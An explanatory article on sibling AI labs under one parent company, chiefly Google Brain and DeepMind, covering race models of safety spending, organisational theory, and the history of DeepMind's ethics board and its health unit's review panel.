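# Rival AI research divisions inside one parent company, and what happened to their safety norms

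## What are rival research divisions, and which companies have had them?

Rival research divisions are AI labs that share a parent company but have separate leaders, staff and research plans, and often compete for the same resources. Several large technology companies have had them. The best documented case is Google, which already had its own AI team, Google Brain, when it bought the London research lab DeepMind in 2014. It kept the two separate until it merged them in 2023. Microsoft, Meta and the large Chinese technology groups have had arrangements that are similar in some respects.

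Rival divisions matter for AI safety because the two labs may disagree about whether a system is ready for release. The executives above them can side with either.

### Terms

A parent company owns a research division and controls its budget, staff contracts and computing power. Sibling labs are two or more AI research groups under the same parent company, as Brain and DeepMind were for nine years. OpenAI and Anthropic compete harder than most sibling labs do, but they are not siblings because they do not share a parent company, so no single executive can move chips from one to the other or order them to merge.

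A safety norm is a habit or expectation about caution that people in a lab follow, written down or not. If researchers always ask a colleague from another project to try to break a model before they demonstrate it, that is a safety norm, even if no manager asked for it. A safety commitment is a stated promise about safety or permitted use, made in a contract, a policy or a public document. From 2018, Google promised in its published AI Principles not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed that language in February 2025, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Staff may keep behaving cautiously after a company deletes a promise, or stop even though the promise remains on its website.

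An autonomy agreement is a contract or term sheet (a written outline of a deal) that gives a lab decision rights its parent company cannot remove on its own. DeepMind wanted one, but by 2021 Google's executives had rebuffed its bid for more structural and decision-making autonomy, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Without such an agreement, a lab may feel independent because its parent has seen no reason to interfere for years, but the parent can still step in whenever it changes its mind.

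An ethics board is a group of people from inside or outside a company who review or restrict its AI work. DeepMind's founders got Google to promise one when they sold it their company.

A release decision is the choice to publish, demonstrate, sell or withhold a model, together with the review that precedes it. Google made one in the summer of 2026, when it held back its Gemini 3.5 Pro model past a June target and then a July one. It did so because the model still lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding, according to unnamed sources in *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times. So a delay is not in itself evidence of caution. Companies hold models back because they are dangerous, embarrassing or not good enough yet, and these reasons can be hard to tell apart from outside.

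### What sibling labs compete for

Computing power is probably the scarcest thing sibling labs want. Training a large model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, during which other teams can't use them. The Decoder's *DeepMind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites CNBC reporting that Google allocates capacity years in advance among research teams, product operations and cloud customers, though priorities can still shift at short notice. Many researchers were reportedly frustrated, partly because Google's cloud business sells the same chips to competitors such as Anthropic. This was after Google had merged its two labs, so a merger evidently doesn't end competition for chips, and the earlier competition can't all be blamed on having two labs.

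The labs also compete for people. Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), an essay by a former Brain researcher whose team worked on machine learning for smell, tries to explain why Google paid hundreds of scientists perhaps ten times a university salary to do open-ended research. Part of the answer is that famous researchers attract other recruits, including the much larger number of engineers who work on ordinary products. The author, for example, had never thought of applying to Apple, which had no visible presence in machine learning. The author treats prestige as a recruiting expense and doubts that a company otherwise gains much from it, since prestigious researchers cost more to keep.

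For some time, Google tied researchers' promotions to outside recognition of their work, according to the essay, so being first with a result could affect a person's rank and presumably their pay. Brain published more at the leading conferences than many entire universities. Publishing is a release decision, and staff whose careers depend on papers have a personal reason to disclose their work.

Rival divisions also compete for a place in the company's products, and Google's two labs started from different positions. According to Google DeepMind, Brain began in 2011 inside X, Google's unit for speculative projects, to explore what modern AI could do for the company's products and services. Its work went into translation, search ranking and advertising. DeepMind was founded a year earlier to build general AI systems, drawing on neuroscience as well as engineering, and it tested its early programs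 on Atari games and the board game Go. Its work reached products too, when its speech model WaveNet became the voice of the Google Assistant. But a team whose work is already used in search can more easily justify its funding.

### What the parent company controls

A parent company can take away most of what it gives a lab. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) says the sale to Google gave DeepMind a steady supply of cash, which OpenAI and Anthropic still have to scramble for. But a division depends on one funder, which also employs its staff and owns its machines, whereas a lab that raises money from many investors can look for another. The Modern Descartes essay came out after Google had laid off its author.

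The parent also sets each team's reporting line, the chain of managers above it, which determines who can overrule whom. Before the merger, Brain was part of Google Research, while DeepMind was a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*). Sundar Pichai was by then chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, so both reporting lines ended with him.

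A division's independence can change without any public change of policy. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's cofounder and chief executive, became the lab's chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting to Pichai, but without the title of chief executive. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson replied that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

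### The cases

A company may keep two labs in case one technical approach fails. It may also do so to recruit founders who will join only if it leaves them alone.

Google's purchase of DeepMind fits both explanations reasonably well. The labs had different methods and different ideas of what AI research was for, and the conditions of the sale included some independence from Google, as AI Book Review notes in its account of a recent biography of Hassabis. A company can also insure itself by investing in a lab it doesn't own. The Modern Descartes essay interprets Google's $400 million investment in Anthropic as a hedge that reflects poorly on Google's own researchers. Microsoft went much further in backing an outside lab, OpenAI.

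| Company | Units | Years side by side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | Google Brain; DeepMind | 2014 to 2023 | Google merged them as Google DeepMind |
| Microsoft | Its own research and product labs; OpenAI, a partner it does not own | Since 2019 | The two remain separate companies; Microsoft also builds models of its own |
| Meta | FAIR, a research lab; a generative AI product group; Superintelligence Labs | From 2023 | Meta put its AI groups under the Superintelligence Labs name in 2025 |
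| Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent | Central research labs; cloud and product teams that train their own models | From about 2021 for large language models | No single outcome; each company has reorganised in its own way |

Only the Google row is a clean example, because it has two established labs, one owner, and a definite start and end. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and supplied it with computing power, but OpenAI is not strictly a sibling of Microsoft's labs. Microsoft's managers cannot reassign OpenAI's staff, and what influence they have comes from contracts and money. The case is still useful for comparing control by contract with control by reporting line. Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, links the two cases, because Microsoft hired him in 2024 to run its consumer AI division.

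Meta divided its AI work mostly by function. FAIR, whose initials now stand for Fundamental AI Research, did long-term work and published much of it, while the product group had to release products. The newest unit, Superintelligence Labs, is still growing. Dina (2026), in *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*, reports that Meta bought a coding start-up for it in November 2026. The Chinese groups are the hardest to classify because much less of their internal history is public. They have had several teams training similar models within the same company, which is perhaps closer to direct competition than anything at Google.

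### The evidence

Almost everyone who has described these labs had some stake in how the story was told, and the likely bias depends on the kind of source.

Official memos are good sources for dates, job titles and reporting lines. When Google merged its labs, Google DeepMind (2023) published Hassabis's message to staff, which is the best source on who would report to whom but a poor one on why the merger happened. Hassabis praises the "phenomenal" teams on both sides and writes of building AI "safely and responsibly", but he doesn't mention any rivalry between them. Gizmodo's *Call Me ‘DeepBrain’* presented the same news as the end of a rivalry. CSET thought the primary cause was the threat that Microsoft and OpenAI posed to Google's search business, with frustration inside both labs as a possible secondary cause. These accounts do not strictly contradict each other, but the memo alone would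 give a reader an odd picture of the merger.

Court records have a different weakness. Lawyers choose exhibits to win a case, so evidence that helped neither side may remain unpublished. But the records can show what executives told each other at the time, because they include sworn testimony and emails that the writers didn't expect strangers to read. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has brought out private correspondence about OpenAI and Microsoft, though it offers only outsiders' views of Google's labs.

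A leaked document may not represent the company's view. An internal Google essay leaked to the press in May 2023 argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over freely available models. Many readers took it for the company's opinion, but a single engineer had written it. Similarly, a leaked draft contract is evidence that someone proposed its terms, not that anyone signed it.

The biography is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Mallaby had more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis and also spoke to rivals, business partners and an estranged cofounder, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, a page from Mallaby's own employer. That much access is valuable for describing private negotiations, which few others witnessed, but it also gives Hassabis a large say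 in which episodes come up and what they meant. Mallaby concludes that Hassabis's goal "is scientific enlightenment, not money or power." A former employee who spoke to Nolan was less admiring and described a leader "known but not seen". Google answered that Hassabis was present and covered the working hours of both London and California. These accounts may all be accurate and differ because some people worked more closely with him than others.

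Anonymous staff are the least desirable source on safety norms, but it is rarely possible to do without them. Norms may survive only in people's memories of how they used to work, whereas anyone can compare a written commitment with its next version. Nolan's article draws on three current employees and one former employee, and the Reuters story draws on seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development. Such testimony probably leans towards grievance, because people who are content with their employer have less reason to call a reporter, and each speaker sees only part of the organisation. Accounts that former staff publish openly are easier to weigh. The Modern Descartes author says that the essay dates from December 2022, that publishing it while at Google might have looked bad, and that it appeared only after the severance cheque had cleared, so readers can allow for possible bias.

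It is also easy to mistake repeated reporting for independent evidence. The Business Times article is republished Reuters reporting, and the remark in The Decoder about shifting chip priorities comes, via CNBC, from one unnamed person. Ten articles may therefore rest on a single conversation, in which case they count as one source.

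## Why might competition inside one company make its labs less careful, or more?

Two labs with the same owner have a reason to hurry, since the first to get a result gets the credit and perhaps the next allocation of chips. But an accident at either lab would hurt both, which gives them a reason to hold back. Which reason is stronger probably depends on how much each lab minds losing to the other, and a simple model of AI races is built around that quantity.

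### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

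Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity here means only how much a team minds losing, so two labs can be polite to each other and still have a high e.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by D, which Armstrong and colleagues write as Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the follower, because its AI would work with roughly that probability. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). So the follower stays behind as long as

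s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing, which is s = min(1, D/e), and the chance of disaster is 1 − s. If it chose more, the follower would get ahead by taking fewer precautions, and the leader would have to drop some of its own to regain the lead. Because e measures the follower's ill will, even a leader with none has to cut precautions if the lab behind it badly wants to win.

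Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and mention unequal levels only as a possible refinement. That refinement suits sibling labs, which may mind each other's success less than an outsider's. The numbers below come from extending the model in this way, with values of enmity (e) invented for illustration. In each row the follower is 0.2 behind the leader.

| Who is behind | Enmity e | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
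|---|---|---|---|
| An outside rival | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A sibling lab | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A friendlier sibling lab | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

In the middle row, with the leader's safety at 0.5, the sibling could win with safety just under 0.3. Winning would then be worth just under 0.3 to it, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. Capabilities are the same in all three rows, so a common owner could make a large difference just by getting its labs to mind each other's success less.

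But companies with sibling labs also have outside competitors. Suppose a friendly sibling is 0.1 behind the leader in capability, with e = 0.1, and an outsider is 0.3 behind, with e = 1. The sibling alone would allow the leader a safety level of s = 0.1/0.1 = 1, but the outsider allows only 0.3/1 = 0.3. The leader has to respect both limits, so it chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 0.7. The outsider sets the limit even though it is the least capable of the three, because it minds losing ten times as much as the sibling does. Making the siblings even friendlier would not change the result. If the outsider closed the gap to 0.1, safety would fall to 0.1 however well the siblings got on.

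Merging the sibling labs might not help much either, although fewer teams usually means less risk in this model. When no team knows anyone's capability, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and μ is the highest capability a team could have. With μ and e both at 1, going from three teams to two raises safety from a third to a half. But in the example with a known outsider 0.3 behind, a merger leaves the limit on safety at 0.3 unless the combined lab is also more capable. If pooling staff and chips added 0.2 to the lead, the limit would rise to 0.5, but because of the bigger lead rather than the end of the rivalry.

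### A parent with a veto

The teams in the model have no boss, but a real parent company can refuse to release a lab's AI system. A lab gains little by skimping on precautions if its parent will then block the release, so a reliable veto could largely end the race between sibling labs.

A veto puts the company at a disadvantage against an outsider. If the parent in the same three-lab example forbids its two labs to release anything short of complete safety, the outsider can win with safety just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster drops from 0.7 to about 0.3. But the company loses, and if it minds losing as much as the outsider does, its payoff is 0 instead of the 0.3 it would have got from racing. Requiring safety of only 0.4 is worse for everyone, because the outsider then wins with safety just under 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to about 0.9. These toy figures shouldn't be taken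 literally, but they suggest why an owner might keep a veto for years and drop it when an outsider gets close.

Gan (2026) gets a related result in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a more detailed model in which three labs divide their computing power among research, safety and customers. In Gan's main scenario, the racing labs face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and a rule limiting research speed at all three would cut it to about 6 percent. If one lab slows to that pace alone, its rivals reduce research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so the comparison is more useful than the levels. A parent company with two labs can apply the rule to both, which is better than applying it to one,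 but it can't bind labs owned by others.

Economists often represent a common owner as someone who maximises the joint profit of all the units. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, compare that benchmark with competition and find that competition can go wrong in two ways. Firms may deploy too early to get a first-mover advantage, which is more likely when their technologies are alike, or they may wait too long, hoping to free-ride on a rival's experiments. Rivalry could therefore make a sibling lab slower if it prefers to see how the other lab's release goes first. Many real parent companies also coordinate their labs less than the joint-profit benchmark assumes. Common ownership doesn't coordinate releases if the parent lets each lab pick its own dates.

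Splitting a budget among labs may also make them less careful. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) conclude that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. The firms they model are independent, however, whereas a parent company could in principle protect safety spending at each of its labs.

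### Promotion contests and rivalry

Common ownership doesn't guarantee low enmity (e). Promotions at Google depended for some time on outside recognition, so researchers in two labs working on the same problem were in effect competing for the same credit. Economists call a scheme that rewards people by rank a tournament. According to IZA World of Labor's *The pros and cons of workplace tournaments*, tournaments often get more effort out of people than other contracts do, but they can have bad consequences for managers and workers. If a promotion contest raised the follower's enmity from 0.2 to 0.4, the leader in the two-team example would have to halve its safety.

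Psychologists have some evidence that people behave worse towards a rival than towards an ordinary competitor. Using experiments and an archival study, Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues linked rivalry to more deception, unsportsmanlike behaviour and willingness to use unethical negotiating tactics (*Whatever it takes to win*, 2016). *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) reports that rivalry also increases risk taking. People also try harder when they feel rivalrous towards others who resemble them, according to research cited in *Regulating Organizational Search*. Labs inside one company resemble each other about as closely as competitors can, so they might be more hostile to each other than to outside labs.

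None of this research was done on AI labs, and staff who own shares in the parent company profit when the sibling lab succeeds, which pushes the other way. Whether e is lower inside a company is an open question, and the answer could easily differ between executives responsible for both labs and researchers who work in one.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) comes closer to the subject. The experiment paired participants in a game in which they repeatedly chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward. Unsafe moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then ended at random. Both preregistered hypotheses failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum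 risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, players were more likely to make an Unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result is less certain because it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. The players had no common employer, so the experiment can't show what effect an owner would have. It suggests that carelessness may spread by imitation, and sibling labs generally see each other's choices sooner than outsiders do.

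### Why a company would allow it

Despite these risks, a parent company may have reasons to let its own units compete. Management researchers call the business areas a division looks after its charter, or its "turf" in Galunic and Eisenhardt's *The Evolution of Intracorporate Domains* (1996). Units compete when their charters overlap. In *Intrafirm Competition and Charter Evolution in the Multibusiness Firm*, Birkinshaw and Lingblad (2005) distinguish two forms of this competition. In a "dynamic community", the boundaries between charters keep moving because the company is creating options for an uncertain future. In "coexistence", the boundaries are fairly fixed and the units serve different parts of the market.

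Meta's split between long-term research and products looks more like coexistence. The Chinese groups, with several teams training similar models, look more like a dynamic community, and I expect a race there to be fiercer because the teams are competing for the same prize. *An Evolutionary Theory of Intra-Organisational Competition*, an earlier paper by the same pair (Lingblad and Birkinshaw, 2001), argues that internal competition arises under uncertainty and lasts until the company's own selection process ends it. If so, we should expect a merger once executives think they know which approach works. This literature is about products and efficiency, though, and doesn't settle what happens to the losing team's safety habits.

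### What each unit knows

Sibling labs probably know much more about each other's progress than outsiders do, which can be dangerous in the race model. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a chance of disaster of 0 if neither team knows any capability, a third if each knows only its own, and five twelfths if both know everything. A leader cuts precautions when it can see a rival close behind, but has less reason to when it can't. Friendly teams can be an exception. With e = 0.4 and μ = 1, the risk is about 0.52 when each team knows only its own capability and 0.35 when both know everything, so friendly labs that already know their own capabilities may be safer sharing them.

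Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more favourable to openness. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment and share the risk of a disaster whenever the most advanced AI exceeds a slowly rising safety threshold. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high enough, racing stops being an equilibrium and the leader pauses out of self-interest. At levels in between, either racing or restraint can persist. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm that abandons it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

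The two models disagree mainly because teams in the 2013 model choose once, while firms in the 2026 model can watch and react. Sibling labs deal with each other for years, so the later model seems to fit them better. A parent company can also go beyond disclosure and make its labs share the work itself. In Gan's model, labs slow down to the coordinated pace if they publish every capability finding immediately, because none of them can get ahead. A parent could require this of its own labs, but its outside rivals would still be racing.

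All of these models assume that information is either known or hidden. In a large organisation, people can have the facts and still miss their significance. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls one version of this "structural secrecy", in which an organisation's structure keeps people who could act on a problem from seeing how serious it is, even if nobody is hiding anything. Vaughan developed the idea from the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after rubber O-ring seals failed.

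NASA had known for years before the Challenger launch that flights were damaging the shuttle's seals. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how the engineers working on the problem prepared thick packages of charts and argued about them for whole days. Each higher level of review got a shorter version, and the top level got "two pages and ten minutes", without the contradictory data. NASA's outside safety regulators were independent, but they rarely inspected and relied on the engineers to tell them what was serious. The night before the launch, staff at three sites argued over a conference line, and many of them learned what had happened in the other rooms only when they read Vaughan's draft years later.

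Like NASA's top reviewers, a parent company that reviews two labs can veto only what reaches it, and it relies on summaries the labs write themselves. Rivalry may make those summaries less candid, since admitting a weakness could help the other lab in the next round of budgets. But the other lab also has the expertise and motive to question a summary, which a busy executive may lack. Rivalry could therefore improve the review if the parent lets the labs inspect each other's work.

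Vaughan also found that many of the supposed violations at NASA followed the agency's rules, although Vaughan had expected to find, as a presidential commission had concluded, that managers broke rules under schedule pressure. Engineers and managers had agreed, launch after launch, to accept slightly more damage. One manager recalled spending far more time on faulty parachutes than on eroding seals, because losing a booster rocket was expensive, whereas the erosion "didn't have serious economic consequences." A lab under competitive pressure might lower its standards in the same gradual way, while following its own rules and without anyone feeling reckless.

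### Policies that don't touch the work

Written rules can also stop matching what people do, which Meyer and Rowan (1977) call decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argue that many organisations adopt offices, programmes and procedures because outsiders expect a responsible organisation to have them. Those procedures often get in the way of daily work, so the organisation keeps them for show, leaves the work to professionals and avoids inspecting the results too closely. The problem is worst where output is hard to judge, and research and development is one of their examples.

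For an AI company, decoupling might mean an ethics board that meets and publishes principles but never sees a model before release. This needn't involve bad faith. Meyer and Rowan think the confidence that such arrangements create is "in no way fraudulent", and that committed staff often make things work informally. The useful questions are who sees the evidence before a release decision and whether that person has ever stopped a release.

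### Four claims to test

The company histories can support or count against four claims based on these ideas. The claims partly conflict, but more than one may be true of the same company at different times.

If competition inside a company leads labs to cut corners, a lab that has fallen behind its sibling would shorten its reviews or release sooner, and people there would mention the sibling as a reason. A release rushed to beat an outside competitor isn't evidence of this. Publishing a lot isn't either, unless someone can point to a precaution the lab dropped in order to publish first.

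A common owner restrains both labs. The best evidence for this would be a parent company that blocked a release on safety grounds against one lab's wishes and held the other lab to the same standard. A delay alone wouldn't be enough, since a parent also has commercial reasons to wait.

Outside competition may matter more than internal structure. If it does, release decisions should change more when an outsider launches a product than when a company changes its reporting lines. ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 provides a way to check this. Companies with different internal structures should also respond to the same launch in similar ways. *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* reports that, in a field experiment with 12,761 small and medium-sized firms, encouraging managers and workers to cooperate on safety reduced accidents, and that the effect was stronger where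 market competition was low. This support is indirect, and I treat it as a hint because accidents at small firms differ greatly from decisions about AI models.

After a merger, the norms of the unit closest to revenue prevail. The reasoning is that this unit has deadlines the parent company cares about and can more easily justify its budget. Something similar happened at NASA without a merger. After budget cuts, its leaders sped up the launch schedule to secure funding, and in Vaughan's account a culture of pure science came to resemble a production line. The claim would fail if the research lab's leaders took over and its review habits spread to the product teams. Testing it means comparing what staff did before and after the merger, as well as what the policies promised, because practice could change while every written commitment stayed the same. It also means allowing for outside pressure,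 since companies tend to merge their labs when they are already worried about a competitor.

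## What did Google's ethics boards and review panels change?

Google and DeepMind set up several bodies to review their AI work, beginning with an ethics board that DeepMind's founders demanded when they sold the company. There is no public evidence that this board ever changed a decision. DeepMind's health business altered some of its practices after a panel of outside reviewers criticised them, but the panel had no say when Google took the unit over.

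### The terms of the 2014 sale

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He changed his mind once large companies began bidding for researchers, according to *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times article based on more than 80 interviews (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). In 2012 Google had paid $44 million to hire Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor, and two graduate students. DeepMind had joined that auction but dropped out early.

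Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind, and the founders set two conditions. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would have to oversee its AGI. Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders more money than Google did but refused the conditions, so they sold to Google for $650 million. The ban reportedly covered intelligence work too, which would rule out a good deal of surveillance. (Google's later military contracts put this promise under strain.)

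The founders were evidently serious about the conditions, since they gave up money for them, and Facebook's refusal suggests that at least one buyer expected them to have some effect. It is much harder to establish exactly what Google agreed to, because neither side published the contract. Even the board's independence is unclear. A 2014 profile in MIT Technology Review, which 9to5Google quoted at the time, described Hassabis as setting up an ethics board "inside Google".

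Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, gave a far more detailed account. One person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers, in the year before the sale. Under the agreement, an Ethics Board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created, and Google could not unilaterally take over the lab's intellectual property. The same person said the agreement gave DeepMind "solid legal backing". A second source said all three founders sat on the board.

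DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement. It said only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days", which neither confirms nor denies Hodson's account. Other outlets repeated the story without independently confirming it. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* added a guess that the contract also bound Alphabet, which became the parent company in a later reorganisation. The promise of a board is well documented, and good reporting supports the two sale conditions, but the claim that the board has legal control of AGI comes from one anonymous person.

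Even if that person was right, the agreement was narrow. It concerned AGI, so it apparently gave the board no say over anything DeepMind built before then, and Hodson doesn't report who would decide that a system counted as AGI. Because all three founders were members, the board would also have done more to protect DeepMind's autonomy from Google than to protect others from harm by DeepMind, which is what an ethics board is for.

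The reported terms also covered only DeepMind's technology. No one has reported a similar agreement for Google Brain, so if Brain had built AGI first, the Ethics Board would presumably have had no authority over it. A parent company with two labs can accept limits on one and still develop the same technology without them in the other. This would have given DeepMind's founders another reason to want to stay ahead of Brain, though nobody has reported that they saw it that way.

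### The meeting at SpaceX

Elon Musk had been watching DeepMind for some time before he joined its ethics board. Hassabis visited Musk's rocket factory and argued that AI could threaten humanity as seriously as a world war or an asteroid. Musk then invested $5 million in the company to monitor it, according to *The control key* (2023), a TIME article. A few weeks after the visit, Musk described DeepMind to his friend Larry Page, the cofounder of Google, which later bought it. The sale ended Musk's stake and any oversight it gave him.

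Musk and Page fell out over AI at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win. Musk thought the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life, and the two stopped speaking soon afterwards, according to Metz and colleagues.

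The ethics board first met about a month later, on 14 August 2015, in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk and Page, Google's chief executive, both attended. Three people familiar with the meeting described it to the New York Times, but neither company has published a list of those present. The meeting reached no conclusion, probably partly because Musk and Page's quarrel over whether it would be bad for machines to displace people made it hard for the board to agree on safeguards for AGI.

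Within weeks of the party, Musk had dinner with Sam Altman, who ran a start-up incubator, and several researchers. That dinner led to the founding of OpenAI at the end of 2015, which ended the board in its original form because DeepMind could hardly show unpublished research to a member who was funding a competing lab. DeepMind's founders had wanted outsiders who understood AGI and took its dangers seriously, but in 2015 there were few such people, and some of them wanted to build AGI themselves.

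In January 2016, shortly after OpenAI's launch, a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis whether DeepMind would publish anything about the board. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," Hassabis replied, according to *deep mind* (2018), a blog's copy of a Guardian article. The board had been convened, but the claim that it was progressing very well is hard to reconcile with what had just happened, unless DeepMind was already planning to appoint new members. Hodson's source still spoke of the board as existing in 2019, so it may have continued in name only or with different people.

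The Guardian asked both companies about the board several times after the sale and got no other answer on the record. The companies never named the board's members. Google was more open about the council it appointed in 2014 on the European "right to be forgotten", publishing its membership and holding its meetings in public.

Suleyman seems to have been uneasy about the arrangement. When asked in 2016 what gave Google the right to choose the members without oversight, he said he had raised the same point with Page (Nature World News, 2016). He also said that the board would focus on fully general learning systems, and that the risks it was originally concerned with were decades away. If so, the board had little to do in the meantime, while DeepMind's products were already raising questions about patient records.

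### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind Health, which Suleyman led, started in February 2016. Its main product was Streams, a mobile app that warned doctors and nurses when a patient's blood tests suggested acute kidney injury. Streams displayed alerts from a standard National Health Service (NHS) formula and used no AI at this stage. But it needed identifiable medical records, and DeepMind belonged to the same corporate group as Google, so Suleyman recruited nine unpaid outsiders to scrutinise the unit. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel.

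The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) had generous terms. It received £50,000 a year from DeepMind, had its own secretariat, and could hire any expert without asking permission. Members signed no confidentiality agreements and could talk freely to the press. They had to publish an annual report but otherwise set their own agenda. Suleyman wrote that he had chosen people who could be angry and critical, because "We need people like that, to yell at us." Hetan Shah, executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies working with sensitive data should do the same.

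The panel's most serious case began before the panel was set up. In October and November 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, sent DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients to test Streams. The original agreement was between the trust and Google UK. New Scientist drew attention to the agreement in April 2016, and the trust signed a better contract with DeepMind that November.

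On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law, partly because the hospital hadn't adequately told patients that it would use their records in a test (Wired-GOV, *Royal Free*, 2017). A law firm's note, HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017), says the hospital failed to comply with at least four of the Data Protection Act's principles. The regulator's record, ICO's *Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust* (2017), also names the hospital as at fault. Some coverage was less accurate about who was at fault. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* said the regulator had found that DeepMind itself handled the data unlawfully.

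The panel published its first, fairly gentle report two days after the ruling. Peter Wainman, a lawyer the panel had hired, concluded that DeepMind had only processed the records on the hospital's behalf, and found no evidence that the company had broken its contracts or breached confidence. The reviewers therefore left the legal fault with the hospital, whose conduct they had no role in reviewing. They criticised the original agreement as unclear, and Wainman thought DeepMind had done too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with its other data.

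DeepMind criticized itself more harshly than its reviewers did. It said it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules on patient data. It also said it "got that wrong" when it thought of Streams as a tool for clinicians, because DeepMind should have been accountable to patients too, and that it needed "to do better."

### The 2018 report

The second report was more searching because the reviewers had begun to examine the unit's owner. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) drew up twelve principles on matters such as privacy, reasonable profit and openness to staff concerns, and DeepMind Health agreed to let the panel judge it by them. The panel then asked how the unit meant to make money. It might profit abroad from experience gained in Britain, promote other Google services such as cloud storage, or be a charitable venture. DeepMind Health had discussed this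 with the panel in detail but had not settled all of it.

The panel also asked what would stop Alphabet from one day ordering DeepMind Health to break its promises. The law would still apply after a change of management, but the unit had promised to go beyond the law, and a new chief executive might drop those promises. It recommended that DeepMind Health look for ways to make its public commitments reliable even where they weren't legally binding.

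DeepMind Health's website stated that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", yet a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. The reviewers thought the cloud was a sensible choice because it was secure, and they saw no plan to use patient data for advertising, but they wanted the unit to explain in plain language what "connected" meant. They also worried that hospitals could become locked in to DeepMind's systems. TechCrunch later linked the worry about monopoly to hospitals getting Streams essentially free for the first five years.

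Google answered the question about Alphabet within five months, when DeepMind announced on 13 November 2018 that the Streams team would join Google. In *Scaling Streams with Google*, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) called the move a major milestone and promised that hospitals would keep control of patient data, but they didn't mention the panel. Hodson reported that freedom of information requests showed DeepMind had given its partner hospitals three days' notice.

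Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". Hodson thought this promise seemed to have been broken. DeepMind replied that no contract had yet moved to Google, that none would without the hospital's consent, and that making Streams a Google service did not let Google use the data for other products. The reply is a fair defence on data use, but it doesn't do much to answer the reviewers' broader point, because people who hadn't made the promise would now have to keep it.

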